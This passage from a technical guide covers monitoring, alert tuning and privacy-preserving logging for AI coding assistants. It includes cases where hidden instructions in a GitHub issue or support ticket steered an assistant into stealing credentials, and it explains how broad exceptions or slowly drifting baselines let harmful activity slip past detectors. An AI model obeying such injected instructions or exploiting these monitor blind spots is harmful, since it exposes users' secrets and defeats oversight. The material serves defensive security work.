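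The main advantage of a session is that it contains more evidence. The previous section assumed that its sequence rule, a sensitive read followed by a transfer, matched 0.01% of harmless sessions. Across 5,500 sessions a day, that is about one false alarm every two days. However, the same rule matched only 20% of harmful sessions, so it missed most of them. Axelsson calls the choice of how much data to examine at once the unit of analysis problem. A theft that starts in one session and ends in another may not look harmful in either.

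### What organisations have published

Few organisations have published alert figures for coding assistants. Elastic's figures count events, not alerts. Uber's are more useful. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ADR*, describe its monitoring system, which covers over 7,200 machines and more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. One language model screens the activity, and a second investigates whatever the first flags, with access to source code, company policies and descriptions of known attacks. Uber's analysts gave each resulting alert one of three labels:

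- 34% were true positives, most often exposed credentials.
- 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mainly authorised security testing.
- 49% were false positives, largely from complex sessions such as the analysis of a large codebase.

The 49% is the share of alerts that were false, not the share of harmless sessions that raised an alert. Li and colleagues don't give the total number of alerts, so nobody can calculate the false-positive rate or the daily workload from these figures. Precision is either 34% or 51%, depending on whether authorised tests count as real. Both are far above the table's figures, probably in part because Uber counts accidental leaks. Uber found hundreds of exposed credentials, so real problems there were much more common than one a month.

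Uber soon had more credential alerts than people could review, and many credentials had already left the company by the time an alert appeared. Uber responded with a hook that blocks prompts containing text that looks like a secret before they are sent to the model. Of 212 unique credentials it flagged, 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%. This approach suits secrets because many have a recognisable format.

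Uber also tested its detector on 260 harmless tasks and got no false alarms, while three other detectors wrongly flagged 30 to 40 of the same tasks. The true rate for Uber's detector could still be above zero. If it were 1%, a test of that size would have about a 7% chance of finding no false alarms, and 10,000 sessions a day would produce about 100 of them.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an actual false-positive rate, but for a classifier that blocks actions instead of alerting analysts. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls in a set of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. Its fast first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%, but a slower second stage clears most of those. The full classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and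 30%.

At Elastic's volume, a rate of 0.4% would mean about 870 false alarms a day if each event went through the classifier. Anthropic can tolerate that rate because a wrongly blocked assistant usually tries another approach, so a false alarm leads to one retry and takes none of an analyst's time. False alarms are much more disruptive when they interrupt a developer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of detecting unauthorised agents, warns that a detector that interrupts every build will lose its users' trust within a day. A rule that requires approval therefore needs a lower false-positive rate than one that adds events to a review list.

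### Tuning a rule

The example below uses invented numbers for a new rule that alerts on credentials reads.

1. **Run it silently.** For two weeks, the rule writes its matches to the log but notifies nobody. It produces 2,800 matches, or 200 a day.
2. **Sample and label.** An analyst picks 200 matches at random and investigates them. The analyst finds that 120 repeat another alert, 40 are files that contain no credentials, 30 come from a known deployment tool, and 10 are other harmless reads that the rule can't easily distinguish from theft.
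3. **Group duplicates.** One alert now covers all records of the same read and all repeated reads in one session. If the sample is typical, 1,120 alerts remain.
4. **Narrow the rule.** A more precise file pattern removes the files that contain no credentials, leaving 560.
5. **Add exceptions.** An exception for the deployment tool leaves 140, or ten a day.
6. **Test again.** The team repeats its detection tests, because any of these changes could also have removed real alerts.

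The labels matter more than the total because they show what to change. But even if none of the 200 sampled alerts is a real theft, up to about 1.5% of the rest, or roughly 40 alerts, could be. The rule should therefore keep recording matches it no longer reports.

Grouping alerts can reduce their number and make an attack easier to see. In Elastic's case of the Mac with a tunnel and background jobs, earlier alerts had mostly been about tunnel and VPN programs, along with noisy AI-related alerts. Analysts started from a domain's reputation and a set of related endpoint alerts, and rebuilt one sequence of events from them. An alert that groups duplicates should still list every event behind it.

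Rules that a language model applies can be narrowed by writing clearer instructions. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested models with and without examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover. For one model, adding examples cut needless interruptions from 30.6% to 4.8% of 252 harmless actions and raised the detection rate from 89.3% to 98.2%. Improvement in both figures is encouraging, since tuning usually improves one and worsens the other. But Beno works for a company that sells approval software for agents, the tool calls in the test were synthetic, and a 4.8% false alarm rate is still far too high if every action is checked.

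### Exceptions that hide attacks

An exception is safe only if it covers little more than the harmless activity that caused the false alarm. If a deployment tool reads `~/.aws/credentials` in the billing repository, a hurried analyst might exclude all credentials reads in that repository. The malicious `build.py` from earlier sections could then read the same file there without raising an alert. A narrower exception lists the program, the file and the repositories:

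```yaml
rule: tier-2-credentials-read
program_hash: "sha256:9f2c..."
file: "~/.aws/credentials"
repositories: [billing-api, billing-deploy]
effect: record-only
reason: "The deployment tool signs its requests with this key"
owner: cloud-team@example.com
created: 2026-10-06
expires: 2027-01-04
```

`record-only` keeps the event in the log, so the sequence rule can still use it if the same session later sends data to a new domain. The owner is the person or team that can say whether the tool still needs the exception. The exception expires after 90 days unless the owner renews it with a reason. Without an expiry date, people have little incentive to remove an exception that suppresses alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exclusions for false positives accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules.

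Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes how coding assistants trigger endpoint rules written for human intruders. In one week of June 2026, the actions that triggered these rules included decrypting browser credentials, listing the Windows credential store and writing to the startup folder (The Hacker News, 2026). A broad exception for all of Claude Code's child processes would end those alerts, but it would also have hidden the tunnel and background jobs on the Mac that Elastic investigated.

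Anthropic found that many users had given Claude Code blanket approval for shell commands or interpreters such as Python, to avoid constant prompts. If those approvals had stayed active in auto mode, the classifier would never have checked the commands that could do the most damage. Claude Code now suspends these approvals when auto mode starts but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

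Counting how often each exception applies is an easy safeguard. If an exception normally matches 30 events a month and then matches 3,000, someone should look at what changed.

### Baselines that drift

A baseline that updates automatically can create an exception that nobody approved. Axelsson notes that an attacker can teach an anomaly detector to treat harmful activity as normal.

Suppose a rule raises an alert when a machine's daily credential-file reads exceed twice its average for the previous four weeks. A jump from four reads a day to 43 triggers the alert. But if reads grow by 20% each week, they go from four to 43 a day in 13 weeks without triggering it, because they never exceed about 1.5 times the recent average.

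A misconfigured tool or a new habit among developers can raise the count as gradually as an attacker can. A fixed upper limit catches the slow rise, and so does a comparison with a period that someone has already reviewed, such as the same month last quarter. Days with confirmed problems should stay out of the average. A company may need a new baseline after upgrading an assistant, but someone should check what caused the change before accepting the new baseline.

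### Testing with planted events and replayed sessions

Real attacks are too rare to measure detection, so a company has to stage harmless ones. One test can follow the whole path from the laptop to the analyst:

1. On a test laptop, a tester creates a credentials file that contains a fake key.
2. The tester asks the assistant to read the file and send its contents to a new domain that the company owns.
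3. Someone who knows about the test checks that the events arrived with all their fields, that the rule raised an alert, and that an analyst responded.

If the assistant refuses, that is a good sign, but the transfer rule hasn't been tested. The tester can then run the same commands through a script that the assistant starts. Later tests should read the file in different ways, such as through `cat`, a symbolic link or a subagent. Each test also needs a different domain, because a reused one is no longer new to the company. The rules must not distinguish test events from real ones, or they may handle the two differently.

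Replaying a stored session takes less work. After every change to the rules, the team feeds the session's events into a copy of them and checks that the expected alerts still appear. The team must shift all the timestamps by the same amount and use the destination counts from the original date. A replay tests only the rules, so it can pass even when half the laptops are sending no events.

Both methods favour attacks the team already knows. Axelsson describes tests for the US defence research agency DARPA in which detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks. False-positive rates stayed steady, but he suspects this was because the harmless background traffic hadn't changed. A replay set therefore needs recent harmless sessions as well as attacks. Uber has a language model change known attacks, then runs the new versions in a sandbox. It also staged an attack in which an email created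 a support ticket with hidden instructions, and Cursor read the ticket and sent out credentials.

Detection rates are more useful broken down by type of attack than as one overall figure. Uber's detector found 28 of the company's 42 test attacks (67%), including all five attempts to bypass security controls but only one of five cases of permission abuse. Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. If the alerts catch 18 of 20 planted events, the detection rate for similar events could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

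Tests can't show what the rules miss in everyday use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends labelling flagged cases to estimate false alarms and sampling unflagged cases to estimate misses. A random sample of unflagged sessions will almost never contain an attack, so it makes sense to sample more heavily from risky ones, such as those that read a credentials file. Each group's result must then be weighted by its share of all sessions, or the estimate will exaggerate the number of misses.

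### Four measures of alert quality

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of alerts that are real problems | 3 of 300 alerts, or 1% |
| Detection rate | Share of harmful events or sessions that raise an alert | 18 of 20 planted events, or 90% |
| Time to detection | Time from the harmful action until a person sees the alert | Half within 12 minutes, the slowest after 5 hours |
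| Log coverage | Share of the assistants' actions that are in the log | 4,750 of 5,000 test actions, or 95% |

Time to detection includes every delay. Uber's collection program runs once an hour, so an event can wait nearly an hour before it leaves the laptop. The slowest cases deserve as much attention as typical ones, because an alert raised at 6 p.m. on a Friday may wait until Monday.

A company can't count the actions its log missed, so it has to estimate coverage from test actions and from machines that run an assistant but send no events. It should do this separately for each assistant and each type of action.

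The monthly report should show the number of alerts next to coverage, the share of all actions that reach the log. Two alerts a week could mean that the rules are well tuned or that half the fleet has stopped reporting. According to Niemi, Cowork's telemetry export fails silently unless the sandbox's network allowlist includes the collector's address. If the rules detect 90% of the harmful actions in the log but the log contains only 60% of all actions, the company detects about 54% of harmful actions.

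### Full logging or sampling

Recording only a sample of events reduces storage costs and works well for averages. At Elastic's volume, a 10% sample contains more than 21,000 events a day, enough to estimate how long tool calls take, how often they fail, and what a model request costs on average.

A security log's usefulness may depend on a single event. If the company keeps a random 10% of events, the chance of keeping the record of a stolen key is 10%. The chance of keeping both the read and the transfer is 1%, so the sequence rule would miss almost every theft. Sampling single events also leaves gaps in Claude Code's event counter, so the counter can't be used to detect lost records. Sampling whole sessions keeps the sequence together but still discards 90% of the attacks. The company could instead wait until each session ends and keep only the suspicious ones, but then the log would contain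 only what the current rules flag. If the company learned about a new malicious domain a month later, it couldn't search the sessions it had thrown away.

A company can usually afford to log all of the assistant's own events. If each event takes 2 KB, 217,000 events a day come to about 430 MB, or 160 GB a year for the whole company before compression and indexing. Detailed performance traces can be far larger, but the company can keep only a sample of those while keeping every tool call, permission decision and login.

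## Limiting what the log reveals about developers and secrets

Storing every event costs little, but a complete log creates two risks. It records how each developer works, hour by hour, which a manager could misuse. It can also accumulate passwords and access tokens, which an attacker could steal. A safeguard against one risk may do nothing about the other. Masking passwords still leaves a record of when each developer starts work, and an attacker can use a stolen password even if the log hides developers' names.

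### How work habits and secrets get into the log

Claude Code can export metrics separately from its events. The metrics include lines of code changed, commits, pull requests and active time, which separates the developer's typing and reading from the assistant's running time. Each metric includes the developer's email address when it is available. Anthropic suggests using the line counts to measure productivity, and a manager could use them to rank developers. The alert rules in the earlier sections don't need these metrics, so a security team can set `OTEL_METRICS_EXPORTER` to `none` in managed settings and export only events.

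Secrets often enter the log through shell commands. An assistant may put a token in a `curl` header or a password in a database URL, and Claude Code records the full command when detailed logging is on.

Tool results can contain secrets too. On the blog of the software company GitButler, Chacon shows the data that Cursor sends to a hook before reading a file. The data includes the file's contents, in this example a script containing a GitHub access token. According to Cursor's *Hooks*, hooks also receive the full output of each shell command and the full result of each MCP call. The same page has a sample audit script that writes everything it receives to a file in `/tmp`. The sample configuration runs this script on prompts, command output and file edits, so a company that copied it unchanged would probably log secrets on the first day.

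### Four levels of capture

Claude Code has separate settings for most kinds of content, and all of them are off by default.

| Level | Claude Code setting | What investigators can do | What a leak would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action metadata | None, included in the basic events | See which tools ran, when, and how each call got permission | Working hours, pace and habits |
| Tool arguments | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Apply the file and URL rules, and trace commands | Secrets in commands and URLs, project names, internal addresses |
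| Prompts and responses | `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS`, `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` | Compare an action with the request, and find links in answers | Pasted secrets, product plans, private remarks |
| File contents and API bodies | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT`, `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | Read the text that may have steered the model | Source code, customer data, secrets in any file the assistant read |

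Chen and colleagues describe a theft in which hidden instructions in a GitHub issue led an assistant to steal AWS credentials. With metadata alone, an investigator would see a successful file read and a later command. Tool arguments add the credentials file's path and the outside address. The prompt shows that the developer had asked for a summary of issues and an update to the documentation, neither of which required AWS credentials. The full contents include the hidden instructions but also the AWS key, so logging them creates another copy of the stolen secret.

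If a company turns on prompt logging in Claude Code, the tool also logs responses by default. To log only prompts, the company has to set `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES=0`.

Tool arguments may also include some file contents. Anthropic states that events don't contain raw file contents, but it also describes `tool_input` as the tool's arguments, with each value cut off at 512 characters. When an assistant writes a file, the new text is one of those arguments, and a short `.env` file fits within 512 characters. A company can check its own log for this with the fake-password test described earlier for Gryph.

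`OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` works only with traces and adds tool inputs and outputs, up to 60 KB each by default. `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` logs the most, because each request body contains the whole conversation so far. If a password enters the conversation just before the fifth request of a 40-request session, up to 36 request bodies can contain it, and deleting it from the log later requires finding every copy.

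### Elastic's and GitHub's choices

Elastic chose to record commands, file paths and tool names in its Cursor log, but not prompts, responses or file contents. It could then tell its engineers that the log was comparable to ordinary process auditing and that nobody was reading their code or conversations. Elastic credits this limit with making the rollout discussion "straightforward instead of adversarial". It acknowledges that, as a result, the log doesn't show intent.

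GitHub's session stream includes full request and response bodies. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) presents the stream as a way for companies to see agent sessions directly and manage AI use across all Copilot clients. Full bodies are especially valuable for cloud agents because the stream may be the only record of their sessions. However, GitHub delivers everything in a single `body` field, so a company that wants tool calls without prompts has to separate them itself, preferably before the records reach the SIEM.

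Elastic has made different choices for different products. The Claude Code settings that Niemi published for Elastic's security team turn prompt logging on, because the preceding prompt helps explain why the assistant ran a command. Neither of the company's posts explains the difference.

In Elastic's Cursor design, each log entry keeps the original hook data under `raw`, which can include file contents and command output. Elastic labels the data in its sample entry as abridged, but the post doesn't list what the script removes, so anyone copying the design should check. A safer script copies only approved fields into `raw`. The company then has to approve any field that Cursor adds later, but a new field containing file contents can't enter the log unnoticed.

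For most companies, tool arguments are the right level of detail to log all the time. The file and URL rules can't work without them, while prompts and file contents help mainly with the few sessions that someone investigates. Logging prompts and file contents may be justified for cloud agents if few people can read them and the company deletes them quickly.

### Redact before the data leaves the machine

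Redaction replaces a secret with a marker. Anthropic recommends filtering sensitive values in the system that receives the telemetry, but by then the secret has crossed the network and may be in a queue or a backup. A hook script can redact its entry before writing it. For Claude Code's own export, the company can run a small collector on each laptop that redacts secrets and forwards the rest. The collector should run under a separate account so that the assistant can't change it.

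A redacted command might look like this:

```
Before: curl -H "Authorization: Bearer ghp_Example123" https://api.github.com/user/repos
After:  curl -H "Authorization: Bearer [github-token:7c1e]" https://api.github.com/user/repos
```

The marker keeps the type of secret and a short fingerprint computed with a secret key. If the same fingerprint appears in two commands, they probably used the same token, and an analyst can tell this without seeing the token. The host and path stay in the log because the destination rule depends on them.

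Pattern matching works well for tokens with a fixed format, such as GitHub's `ghp_` prefix. It can miss an ordinary password, as in `mysql -pSummer2026`, or an encoded token. Uber's secret detector has high precision, but precision doesn't measure how many credentials it missed. If Claude Code truncates a value in the middle of a token, the remaining piece may no longer match the pattern, although it still reveals part of the secret.

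SafeDep's tool Gryph redacts secrets and then keeps the log on the developer's machine by default. SafeDep argues that sending every file read and command to a cloud service creates the kind of exposure the audit is meant to detect. A local log suits a developer who wants to check their own assistant. A company investigating a compromised laptop needs a central copy, since malware could alter the local one. Gryph can export its records for this purpose.

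### Restrict fields by role

Elastic compares its Cursor log to DNS logs, which are useful in aggregate but sensitive for individuals. Its general security staff can search the company's other logs, but their role blocks access to every field that starts with `ai_hooks.`. Only the small team that runs the logging system has full access.

The published configuration may still let general security staff read whole log lines. Elastic's software reads each line from a field called `message` and copies the parsed values into `ai_hooks.*`, but the settings in the post don't include a step that deletes `message`. The company should test the restriction by logging in as an ordinary analyst and searching for a known command.

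Before the rollout, Elastic published an internal page explaining what it would collect, who could search the data and why, and linked to the page from the announcement. Staff then asked about edge cases but didn't object to the logging itself, according to the company's own account. If the company later turns on prompt logging, it should update the page first so that the notice stays accurate.

### Replace names with pseudonyms

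An analyst reviewing a daily list rarely needs to know whose sessions are on it, so the collector can replace each email address with a pseudonym and reveal the name only when an alert justifies it. `REVIEW` items could stay pseudonymous until an analyst requests the name. `ALERT` items should immediately identify the person to the analyst on duty, because someone may need to replace a key within minutes.

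The collector has to replace or remove everything in a record that identifies the developer, not just the `user` field. In the sample record for a credentials read, `jdoe` appears in four places, including the file path and the raw data. The laptop's name identifies the same person, and a Git branch may too. The collector also has to keep the parts of the path that the file rule needs.

The obvious way to create a pseudonym is to hash the email address:

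`pseudonym = SHA-256(email)`

An attacker can recover a hashed email address by guessing, even though nobody can reverse SHA-256. In a company with 1,000 employees, the attacker can hash every address on the staff list and look for the matching value, which takes a laptop well under a second. Adding a random value to each address before hashing helps little if the log stores that value next to the hash. The attacker then needs up to 1,000 guesses per person, or a million for the whole company, which is still very fast.

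A keyed hash adds a secret key `K`:

`pseudonym = HMAC-SHA-256(K, email)`

HMAC is a standard method for combining a key with a hash function. If `K` is a random 256-bit value, someone who steals only the log can't test a guess, because they can't compute the pseudonym for any address. Anyone who also gets `K` can reverse every pseudonym with the same 1,000 guesses. The key therefore has to stay outside the log store, in a service that returns a name only when an analyst gives an alert number and a reason.

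Each person keeps the same pseudonym, so someone without the key can still use one known action to identify a person and find all their other actions. A colleague who knows who ran a deployment at 6:12 a.m. on Sunday can find that event and follow its pseudonym through the rest of the log. Changing the key every three months limits how much history one such match reveals. It also resets each user's baseline, so the company can use the team's baseline for the first few weeks, as it would for new employees.

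### Log every search

People who can read the log can look up a colleague out of curiosity. The log system should record who ran each search and when, the search text, the number of results and the related case. Searches for one person without a case number should prompt questions, as should large exports. Someone outside the security team, such as the data protection officer, should review a sample.

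The search record needs protection too. If an analyst searches for a leaked password to find where it appeared, the record will contain that password. Searching for the password's fingerprint instead avoids this.

### Set separate retention periods

Content loses much of its value after an investigation ends, while metadata stays useful for baselines. Reasonable starting periods are:

| Data | Keep for | Reason |
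|---|---|---|
| Prompts, responses and file contents | 14 days | Time to investigate an alert |
| Tool arguments | 90 days | Searches for malicious packages and domains discovered later |
| Action metadata | 12 months | Baselines and slow changes |

Records needed for an open case can be kept longer. To apply different retention periods, the collector has to store each kind of data separately and link the parts by `tool_use_id`. Backups need the same limits, or a deleted prompt will remain in them for years.

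Deletion can conflict with the hash chain from the earlier section, because a checker can't verify an entry after part of it is removed. To avoid this, the chained entry can contain a hash of the content joined to a long random value, while the content and the random value are stored elsewhere. Deleting both leaves the chain intact. It also prevents anyone from confirming a guess about the deleted content, which a plain hash would allow for a short password.

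Claude Code also keeps copies of session transcripts on the developer's laptop, in the home directory, and normally deletes them after 30 days. It emits a `retention_sweep` event when it runs this cleanup, and the `files_past_cutoff` field counts old files that it failed to delete. A value above zero means some session data was kept past the company's limit. The event can also show that Claude Code skipped the cleanup, for example because it couldn't read a settings file.

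### Data-protection and employment law

In the EU, a log linked to a developer is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Pseudonyms don't change this while the company can still reverse them. Article 5 limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, so it is hard to justify collecting every prompt if commands and file paths are enough for the company's alerts.

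Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment describes the processing, tests whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and safeguards. Guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, the former group of EU data-protection authorities, say that systematic monitoring of employees' workstations and internet activity is likely to need one. A company-wide assistant log closely resembles that example, so the company should complete the assessment before rollout.

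The UK's Information Commissioner's Office published guidance in 2023 on monitoring workers under the UK version of the GDPR. The office tells employers to explain the nature, extent and reasons for monitoring and to consider less intrusive methods. It also warns that consent is usually a poor legal basis, because employees may not feel free to refuse.

In Germany, section 87(1), number 6, of the Works Constitution Act gives a works council, the elected body that represents employees, a right of co-determination over technology designed to monitor behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to technology that is capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way, so a security log with user names normally qualifies. Where a works council exists, the employer needs its agreement before introducing the log, or a decision from a conciliation committee if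 they can't agree. The agreement is a good place to set the capture level, the retention periods and a ban on performance reviews based on the log.

The EU AI Act also has logging duties, but they don't normally apply to coding assistants because general programming help isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires the organisations using them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a company uses an assistant to build a high-risk product, the logging duty applies to the product, not the assistant.

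The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A company that uses a model to rate developers from its assistant log could therefore come under the high-risk rules, even though the coding assistant itself does not. Older guides give August 2026 as the start date for the listed uses. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has since moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

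### When limited capture hides intent

Security teams can reasonably object that a log without content omits the evidence they need most, such as the hidden instructions in the GitHub issue. Logging all of everyone's content would capture that evidence, but it would also expose thousands of harmless sessions for every one that needed investigating.

A better answer is to capture content for a short time after a strong alert:

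1. The security team copies the session's existing transcript from the laptop. It may contain the prompt and the tool results from before the alert.
2. The team turns on prompts, responses and tool content for that machine for 24 hours. It should test beforehand whether a running session picks up the new settings.
3. A second person approves the capture and records the alert that justified it. The company tells the developer as soon as doing so won't harm the investigation.
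4. The company deletes the content after 14 days unless a case still needs it.

EU data-protection authorities have suggested something similar for devices that inspect encrypted traffic. In its *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work*, the Article 29 Working Party says an employer can configure such a device to store log data only when it signals an incident.

The trigger has to be rare. If each of the ten daily false alarms in the earlier example started a capture, a company with 900 developers would make about 3,650 unnecessary captures a year, or four per developer. The rule for a sensitive read followed by a transfer would cause about 200.

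Capture that starts after an alert can't record what came before it. In the worked example, the theft took less than two minutes, so the evidence depends on the local transcript. The developer may have deleted that transcript, or malware running under the developer's account may have changed it. If the transcript is gone, the team can fetch the GitHub issue again, but the issue's author may have edited it. Cursor can also run with transcripts turned off, which leaves no transcript to copy.

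Even when full content is logged, Claude Code always removes the model's extended thinking, its longer internal reasoning, from the API bodies it exports. An investigator can read the request, the hidden instructions and the commands that followed, but still has to infer why the model obeyed those instructions.
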